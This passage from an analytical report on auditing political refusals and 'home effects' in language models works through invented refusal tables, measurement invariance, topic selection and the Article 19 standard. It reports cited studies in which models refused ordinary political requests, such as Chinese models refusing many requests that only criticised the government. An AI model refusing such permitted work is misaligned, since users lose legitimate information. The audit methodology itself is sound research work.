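Few of these studies test American or European models on topics that are sensitive in their home countries. Liu and colleagues' experiment does so partly by accident, because it treats Washington and Atlanta as foreign cities, though they are domestic for the American models. The American models refused none of the requests set in those cities, while the Chinese models refused 86% of those set in China. According to Osmonbekov, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick likewise complied with every request for a flyer against Donald Trump in the Oversight Board's study.

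These results are good evidence that American models do not refuse to help with ordinary political activity directed at the US government, but much weaker evidence that the models withhold nothing about the United States. Petitions and protest flyers are legal and common there, so a developer has little reason to block them. Neither study checked whether longer factual answers about American politics omit anything important.

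The clearest sign of a home effect in an American product is still Noels and colleagues' finding that the default filters in a 2024 version of Gemini blocked many answers about American politicians. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) looked for favouritism instead of refusals by testing how four leading models rate world leaders. They found that DeepSeek favours China but also rates some Western leaders highly. A favourable rating is evidence of slant, but a model could give one without withholding anything.

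Almost all the evidence on European models concerns one company, Mistral. Noels and colleagues found that its model refused more often than most Western models, but they report no particular tendency to refuse questions about French or other European figures. In *InfoOps Bench*, Mistral's small models wrote posts about nearly all the harmless claims and nearly all the China-critical ones. This shows no special treatment of China, but the test included no comparable claims against France or the European Union.

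One reason for the imbalance is that China's censors leave a record of blocked pages and deleted posts, which researchers can turn into test questions. A company that quietly limits what its model writes about American or French politics leaves no such public record, so auditors have to guess which topics to test.

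## What would a defensible comparison across countries of origin require?

A fair comparison between models from two countries has to cover topics that are politically sensitive in each country. Even then, differences in raw refusal rates can have several causes. One model may refuse more often on every topic, or one country's topics may draw more refusals from every model. An auditor needs questions that work the same way for every model and a design that separates these causes. The auditor also has to decide which refusals are objectionable.

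### Separating the home effect

In an invented example, an auditor asks model A, from country A, and model B, from country B, about both countries' home topics.

| | Refusals on A's topics | Refusals on B's topics |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 10% |
| Model B | 8% | 25% |

On A's topics alone, model A looks five times worse than model B. On B's topics alone, model B looks two and a half times worse than model A. To explain both results together, the auditor can treat each rate as a sum:

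refusal rate = general level + model effect + topic effect + home effect

The model effect is a model's extra caution on all topics, and the topic effect is all models' extra caution on a particular set of topics. The home effect is any further caution a model shows on questions about its country of origin.

Let h_A and h_B be the two home effects, and let d be the topic effect of A's topics minus that of B's. Subtracting each model's foreign rate from its home rate removes the general level and the model effect:

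40 − 10 = h_A + d

25 − 8 = h_B − d

Adding the two lines removes d and gives h_A + h_B = 47 percentage points. The four rates determine this sum but not how it divides between the models. If A's topics made every model refuse 30 points more often than B's topics did, model A would have no home effect and model B would have one of 47 points. If B's topics instead made every model refuse 17 points more often, model A would have the 47-point effect and model B would have none.

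A model from a third country can provide the missing value, d. Suppose model C refuses 12% of the questions on A's topics and 7% of those on B's. If C has no home effect on either set, d is 5, so h_A = 30 − 5 = 25 and h_B = 17 + 5 = 22. Of model A's 32-point lead in refusals on its own topics, 25 points are its home effect and 7 are general caution, which would raise its refusals on any subject. The two home effects are too close to rank, because their 3-point difference has a standard error of about 8 points with 200 questions per country and all answers treated as independent.

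The calculation assumes that the effects add in percentage points, which is doubtful near 0%, where a model can hardly refuse less often. If the effects instead multiply the odds of refusal, the home effect multiplies model A's odds by about 3.3 and model B's by about 6.9. With the same six rates, A's home effect is slightly larger in percentage points, but B's is about twice as large in odds. An auditor should choose the scale before seeing the results, or report both.

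Adding country C's home topics would let the auditor check the additive assumption, because there would be nine rates and only eight unknowns: the general level, two differences between models, two between topic sets, and three home effects. Model C's rates give the difference between topic sets A and B, model A's give the difference between B and C, and model B's give the difference between C and A. If the effects are additive, these three differences sum to zero, apart from sampling error.

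The calculation also assumes that model C has no stake in either country's topics. Its developer might sell in country A, or its training text might include A's state media. It might also be cautious about requests that could endanger a user in A, as the American models in Liu and colleagues' experiment may have been when a request was set in China. If such a stake adds 3 points to model C's refusals on A's topics, the true d is 2, and the home effects are 28 and 19 rather than 25 and 22. Using several third-country models would help reveal a stake that only one of them has, because their results would differ, but not a caution they all share.

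A small sample would often miss a stake, so failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Liu and colleagues faced a similar problem with their foreign and fictional settings. They used an equivalence test to show that the Chinese models' refusal rates for the two settings probably differed by less than 10 percentage points, rather than reporting only that the difference was not significant. An auditor could set a similar limit for a third-country model, though 10 points would be too loose for the example above.

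### Does a question work the same way for every model?

The subtraction is only valid if the questions have measurement invariance, which V-Dem's vignettes help to establish for its experts. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a definition that Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is the score on a question, ξ is the trait the question should measure, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that respondents with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. In an audit, ξ could be a model's tendency to withhold political information, and g could be the model's origin or the language of the prompt.

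To test for invariance, researchers usually describe each question i with a simple equation:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here α_i is the question's starting level, λ_i (the loading) is how strongly the score follows the trait, and ε_i is noise. The researcher estimates the equation separately for each group and compares the results. Equal loadings mean that a given increase in the trait raises the score by the same amount in both groups. To compare the groups' averages, the researcher also needs equal starting levels.

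Suppose a question about an obscure village protest has a loading of 1 for all models. Its starting level is 5 for models that have information about the protest and 25 for models that don't, because the auditor counts their reply, "I do not know", as a refusal. Two models with the same tendency to withhold information, ξ = 10, would score 15 and 35 if only the first had information about the protest, so the 20-point gap would not reflect a difference in information control.

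Sühr and colleagues warn that auditors cannot assume invariance even between language models, and later results support them. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) examined models that answer a 44-item personality questionnaire in place of real people. DeepSeek V4-Flash and Google's Gemma 4 had significantly different loadings on 22 items, and every pair among the four models compared had at least 16 such items. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites research in which models' scores also differed by 5–20% between translations of the same item.

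A tendency to agree with any statement can also distort the comparison. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires. People who agreed with statements worded in one direction tended to disagree with the reversed statements (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82), whereas models tended to agree with both (+0.61 to +0.81). The questionnaires cover personality and similar traits, so the results do not prove that factual questions about politics have the same problem, but an auditor has to check whether they do.

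A home effect is a failure of invariance, because it means that two models with the same general tendency to withhold information respond differently to the same question. An auditor who discarded every question that failed invariance would therefore discard the evidence of a home effect. The solution is to include anchor questions, such as harmless ones about each country's rivers or railways, and to require invariance only of those. If a model from country A also refuses harmless questions about country A, the likely cause is a crude filter or a gap in its knowledge, not the sensitivity of the topic.

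The standard statistical tests need many respondents, and there are few leading models. Sühr and colleagues add that researchers have not agreed whether to treat a model as one individual or a whole population. Simpler checks can still catch many faulty questions. If a question is translated twice independently and one version draws more refusals from every model, including models from countries with no stake in the topic, the wording is probably at fault. For part of their study, Liu and colleagues added French as a neutral third language to separate effects specific to Chinese from those of any language other than English.

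They also checked whether the Chinese models understood the requests, by having them classify each request in Chinese instead of fulfilling it. Three of the four models completed the whole task, and together they correctly classified 95.2% of the requests that only expressed political criticism as not organizing anyone. In English, the Chinese models had refused 42% of the requests that criticized the government without organizing anyone. They probably did not refuse those requests because they confused criticism with mobilization.

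Raters need similar checks. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models pairs of scenarios about international conflicts that were identical except that the aggressor and the target swapped names. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored how unevenly each model treated the two versions, from 0 to 15. A second judge, GLM-4.7, gave scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher for countries in conflict or tension, but ranked the models almost identically. The judges had different starting levels, in the terms of the equation above, so an auditor can compare models only on scores from the same judge.

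Claude gave nearly the same scores when the countries' names were hidden, which is good evidence that it was not simply reacting to the names. If human raters from every country score the same invented answers, known as anchoring vignettes, their scores can reveal differences in their standards.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to require invariance. *GYROval* reports an argument that full invariance is too demanding for comparisons between cultures, and a reply by Meuleman and colleagues that violations distort the conclusions. For an audit, how strict to be depends on the size of the claimed effect. A wording effect of 5 points would not overturn a combined home effect of 47 points, but it could easily reverse a 3-point difference between two models.

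### Topics, versions, scoring and raters

The auditor should choose topics by the same rule in every country. Suppose country A's list comes from its censors' records, while country B's comes from ordinary newspaper controversies, only half of which anyone in power would want to suppress. A home effect of 44 points on that half and none on the rest would average 22 points across the whole list, making model B look freer than it is. A third-country model would not correct this error, because it measures how sensitive a topic is to outsiders.

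Noels and colleagues applied one rule worldwide, choosing recent political figures with Wikipedia articles in all six official UN languages. That rule is fair, but it selects people who are famous rather than politically sensitive, and each country's list can mix officials with dissidents. Government demands to remove content would be a more targeted source. The Oversight Board notes that Google, Meta and X disclose these demands to some extent. Their disclosures would include little from mainland China, where the authorities block most of these companies' services, and would miss informal pressure everywhere. Panels drawn from opposing political camps in each country could fill the gaps, if every panel received the same instructions.

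Testing open weights and hosted services separately keeps the auditor from attributing a filter's effects to the model, or from overlooking a filter that ordinary users encounter. The Oversight Board wanted to study the underlying models, so it switched off the optional filters of the cloud services it used. Its results therefore should not be compared with refusal rates from a Chinese chatbot app. Liu and colleagues point out that a restriction in the weights accompanies every copy of the model, while a restriction in the service affects only the provider's own users. Comparing weights excludes the leading closed models, such as Claude and Gemini, so an auditor interested in American products also needs to compare hosted services.

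Refusals and omissions should count equally, or a developer could improve its score by replacing refusals with evasive answers. Suppose model D refuses 30% of questions and leaves out a key fact in 10% of its remaining answers, while model E refuses 5% and leaves out a key fact in 40% of the rest. Model D withholds information in 30 + 0.10 × 70 = 37% of cases and model E in 5 + 0.40 × 95 = 43%, so model E withholds more even though it refuses far less often. The auditor should also publish the figures for refusals and omissions separately. In Abboud and colleagues' test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the lowest unevenness score for contested countries partly because it often refused both versions of a scenario, which treats them evenly but doesn't help the user.

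Using raters from several countries reduces the risk that one nation's outlook is mistaken for neutrality. If raters from each country score the same answers, the auditor can estimate how lenient they are towards their own country with the same method used to estimate a model's home effect. Raters who live under harsh speech laws would need anonymity, as RSF's respondents do, because their scores might otherwise reflect what is safe to write.

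Finally, reporting results under several reference points keeps readers from mistaking a ranking that depends on one arbitrary choice for a fact about the models. The invented example shows how much that choice can matter.

| What the auditor reports | Model A | Model B | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on A's topics | 40% | 8% | A |
| Refusals on B's topics | 10% | 25% | B |
| Average of both sets | 25% | 16.5% | A |
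| Home effect in percentage points | 25 | 22 | A, but within the margin of error |
| Home effect as a multiple of the odds | 3.3 | 6.9 | B |

The data support the claim that both models refuse more on their home topics, but not the general claim that one is more restrictive than the other.

### Which restrictions count?

These figures count every refusal as a fault, but some refusals are defensible. Suppose a fifth of the questions on B's topics request material urging violence against an ethnic minority, and model B refuses all of them. Those refusals account for 20 percentage points of its 25% refusal rate. If the auditor excludes those questions, model B refuses 5 of every 80 remaining questions, or about 6%. The auditor would have to make the same exclusions for every model and re-estimate the home effects.

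Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights provides a standard for deciding which restrictions are acceptable. The Covenant is a 1966 treaty with 173 parties, according to the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* status record. Article 19 protects the right to seek, receive and impart information across borders, and allows restrictions only if they meet three conditions. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), the main interpretation of the article, explains what a state must show to meet each one.

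| Condition | What the state has to show |
|---|---|
| Legality | A published law, precise enough for people to follow, that does not give officials unlimited discretion |
| Legitimate aim | Protection of other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals |
| Necessity | A direct and immediate connection between the speech and a specific threat, and a proportionate response that uses the least intrusive effective means |

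The Committee's examples include restrictions that pass the test and others that fail it. It accepted the transfer of a Canadian teacher to a non-teaching post after he published hostile material about a religious community. It rejected a ban on commercial advertising in one language, because the authorities could have protected the other language without restricting speech. The Committee also considers heads of state legitimate targets of criticism and expresses concern about laws against insulting monarchs. A model's refusal to write a limerick about the Thai king would therefore count against it, even though Thai law punishes insulting him.

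The ban in China's Interim Measures on harming the country's image would probably fail the test, both because the phrase is vague and because protecting the national image is not a permitted aim. The American order's phrase "ideological dogmas" is also vague, but the order is a purchasing rule, so the test applies less directly to it.

Article 19 binds states, but many refusals come from a company's own caution. The Oversight Board therefore relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should respect human rights and look for ways to honour them when national law conflicts. An auditor who cannot find the rule behind a refusal can still consider whether a law banning the same answer would pass the Article 19 test.

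Article 19 could serve as a common standard because no single government or AI company wrote it, most of the world's states have accepted it, and the Committee already applies it to websites and other online systems. It also leaves room for different laws, because whether a restriction is allowed depends partly on whether the threat is real in that country. The Committee adds that limits meant to protect public morals must not derive from a single tradition.

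Some states never agreed to be bound by the Covenant, which limits what an auditor can claim. China signed it on 5 October 1998, and Human Rights Watch (2013) was still urging it to ratify 15 years later. According to Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, China is not bound by the specific provisions but, as a signatory, must not defeat the treaty's purpose. Saudi Arabia, another country in the Oversight Board's restrictive group, has not joined. An auditor who finds that a restriction fails the Article 19 test therefore cannot conclude from this that China broke a treaty. The auditor can still use the standard without a government's consent, provided that the report explains why the standard is a good one.

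Other states have accepted the Covenant with exceptions. The Centre for Civil and Political Rights' *Reservations and declarations made by State parties* (2017) lists ten states with reservations or declarations on Article 19, nearly all of them in Western Europe. Italy and Luxembourg wanted to keep licensing broadcasters, while India applies the permitted restrictions in line with its own constitution. Seventeen states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, have exceptions to Article 20, which requires laws against war propaganda and incitement to hatred. Finland justified its reservation by citing the danger to free expression. A model's refusal to write war propaganda could therefore be proper under the Covenant but unnecessary under Finnish law.

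States also read the same words differently. The European Court of Human Rights grants governments a "margin of appreciation", or leeway to judge what their own society needs, but the Human Rights Committee rejects that approach for Article 19. China wants more leeway still, and its delegate told the UN Human Rights Council in June 2026 that countries' independently chosen paths of rights development should be respected, according to CGTN's *China defends human rights position, rebuts Western critics at UN Council* (2026). The United States has also resisted outside scrutiny. It refused to take part in its own UN human rights review in November 2025, according to Mo's *China urges US to resume cooperation with UN human rights review mechanism* (2025) in the state-owned China Daily.

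The test does not settle every case involving laws about history. The Committee considers laws that punish opinions about historical facts to be incompatible with the Covenant. Yet in 1996 it found no violation when France convicted Robert Faurisson for denying that the Nazis used gas chambers to murder Jews. An auditor should put refusals on this subject in a separate category for disputed cases.

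The law of a model's own country is more useful as a second reference point than as the main one. If each model were judged mainly by that law, it could earn a perfect score by refusing everything its government bans. As a second reference point, the law helps identify refusals that it doesn't require, which show how far a developer goes beyond its legal duties.

The dispute over standards also matters less for users abroad. Someone who accepts Beijing's right to regulate speech in China can still object to a user in Brazil getting the same refusal, particularly when a less intrusive method exists. Social media companies, for example, sometimes block a post only in the country whose law forbids it.

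### The worry about moral equivalence

Some people will object to preparing matching lists for a country that imprisons its critics and a country that does not, because readers may infer that the two governments are about equally repressive. A headline based on the invented example, with home effects of 25 and 22 points, could easily give that impression.

Applying the same test to every country can still reveal differences between models. Abboud and colleagues used the same scenarios for every pair of countries, and all seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones. The extra unevenness ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma 4 to 2.11 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B. Scenarios involving China raised the two Qwen models' unevenness scores by a further 1.63 and 2.43 points compared with their other contested pairs. None of the other models,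 including the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.7, showed an increase above 0.55, so the results did not simply divide Chinese models from Western ones.

The same rule can also produce lists of very different lengths. If a search for court orders and official removal demands finds 500 forbidden topics in one country and 20 in another, the auditor should report that difference as a finding. Padding the shorter list with mild controversies until the numbers match would create the false equivalence that critics fear.

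Their objection does identify a real limit of refusal rates. A refusal to describe a massacre counts the same as a refusal to compare two candidates' tax plans, although the first hides far more from the public. Two models can also have equal home effects for different reasons. One developer may face closure for disobeying a censor, while the other is avoiding bad publicity. Alongside the rate, an auditor should therefore report the seriousness of what a model withholds and any evidence of government pressure. Abboud and colleagues caution against treating their scores as general judgements about countries or developers.

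A test limited to Chinese topics, like CAISI's, would not serve these critics any better, because it cannot show that Chinese models withhold more about China than American models do about the United States.
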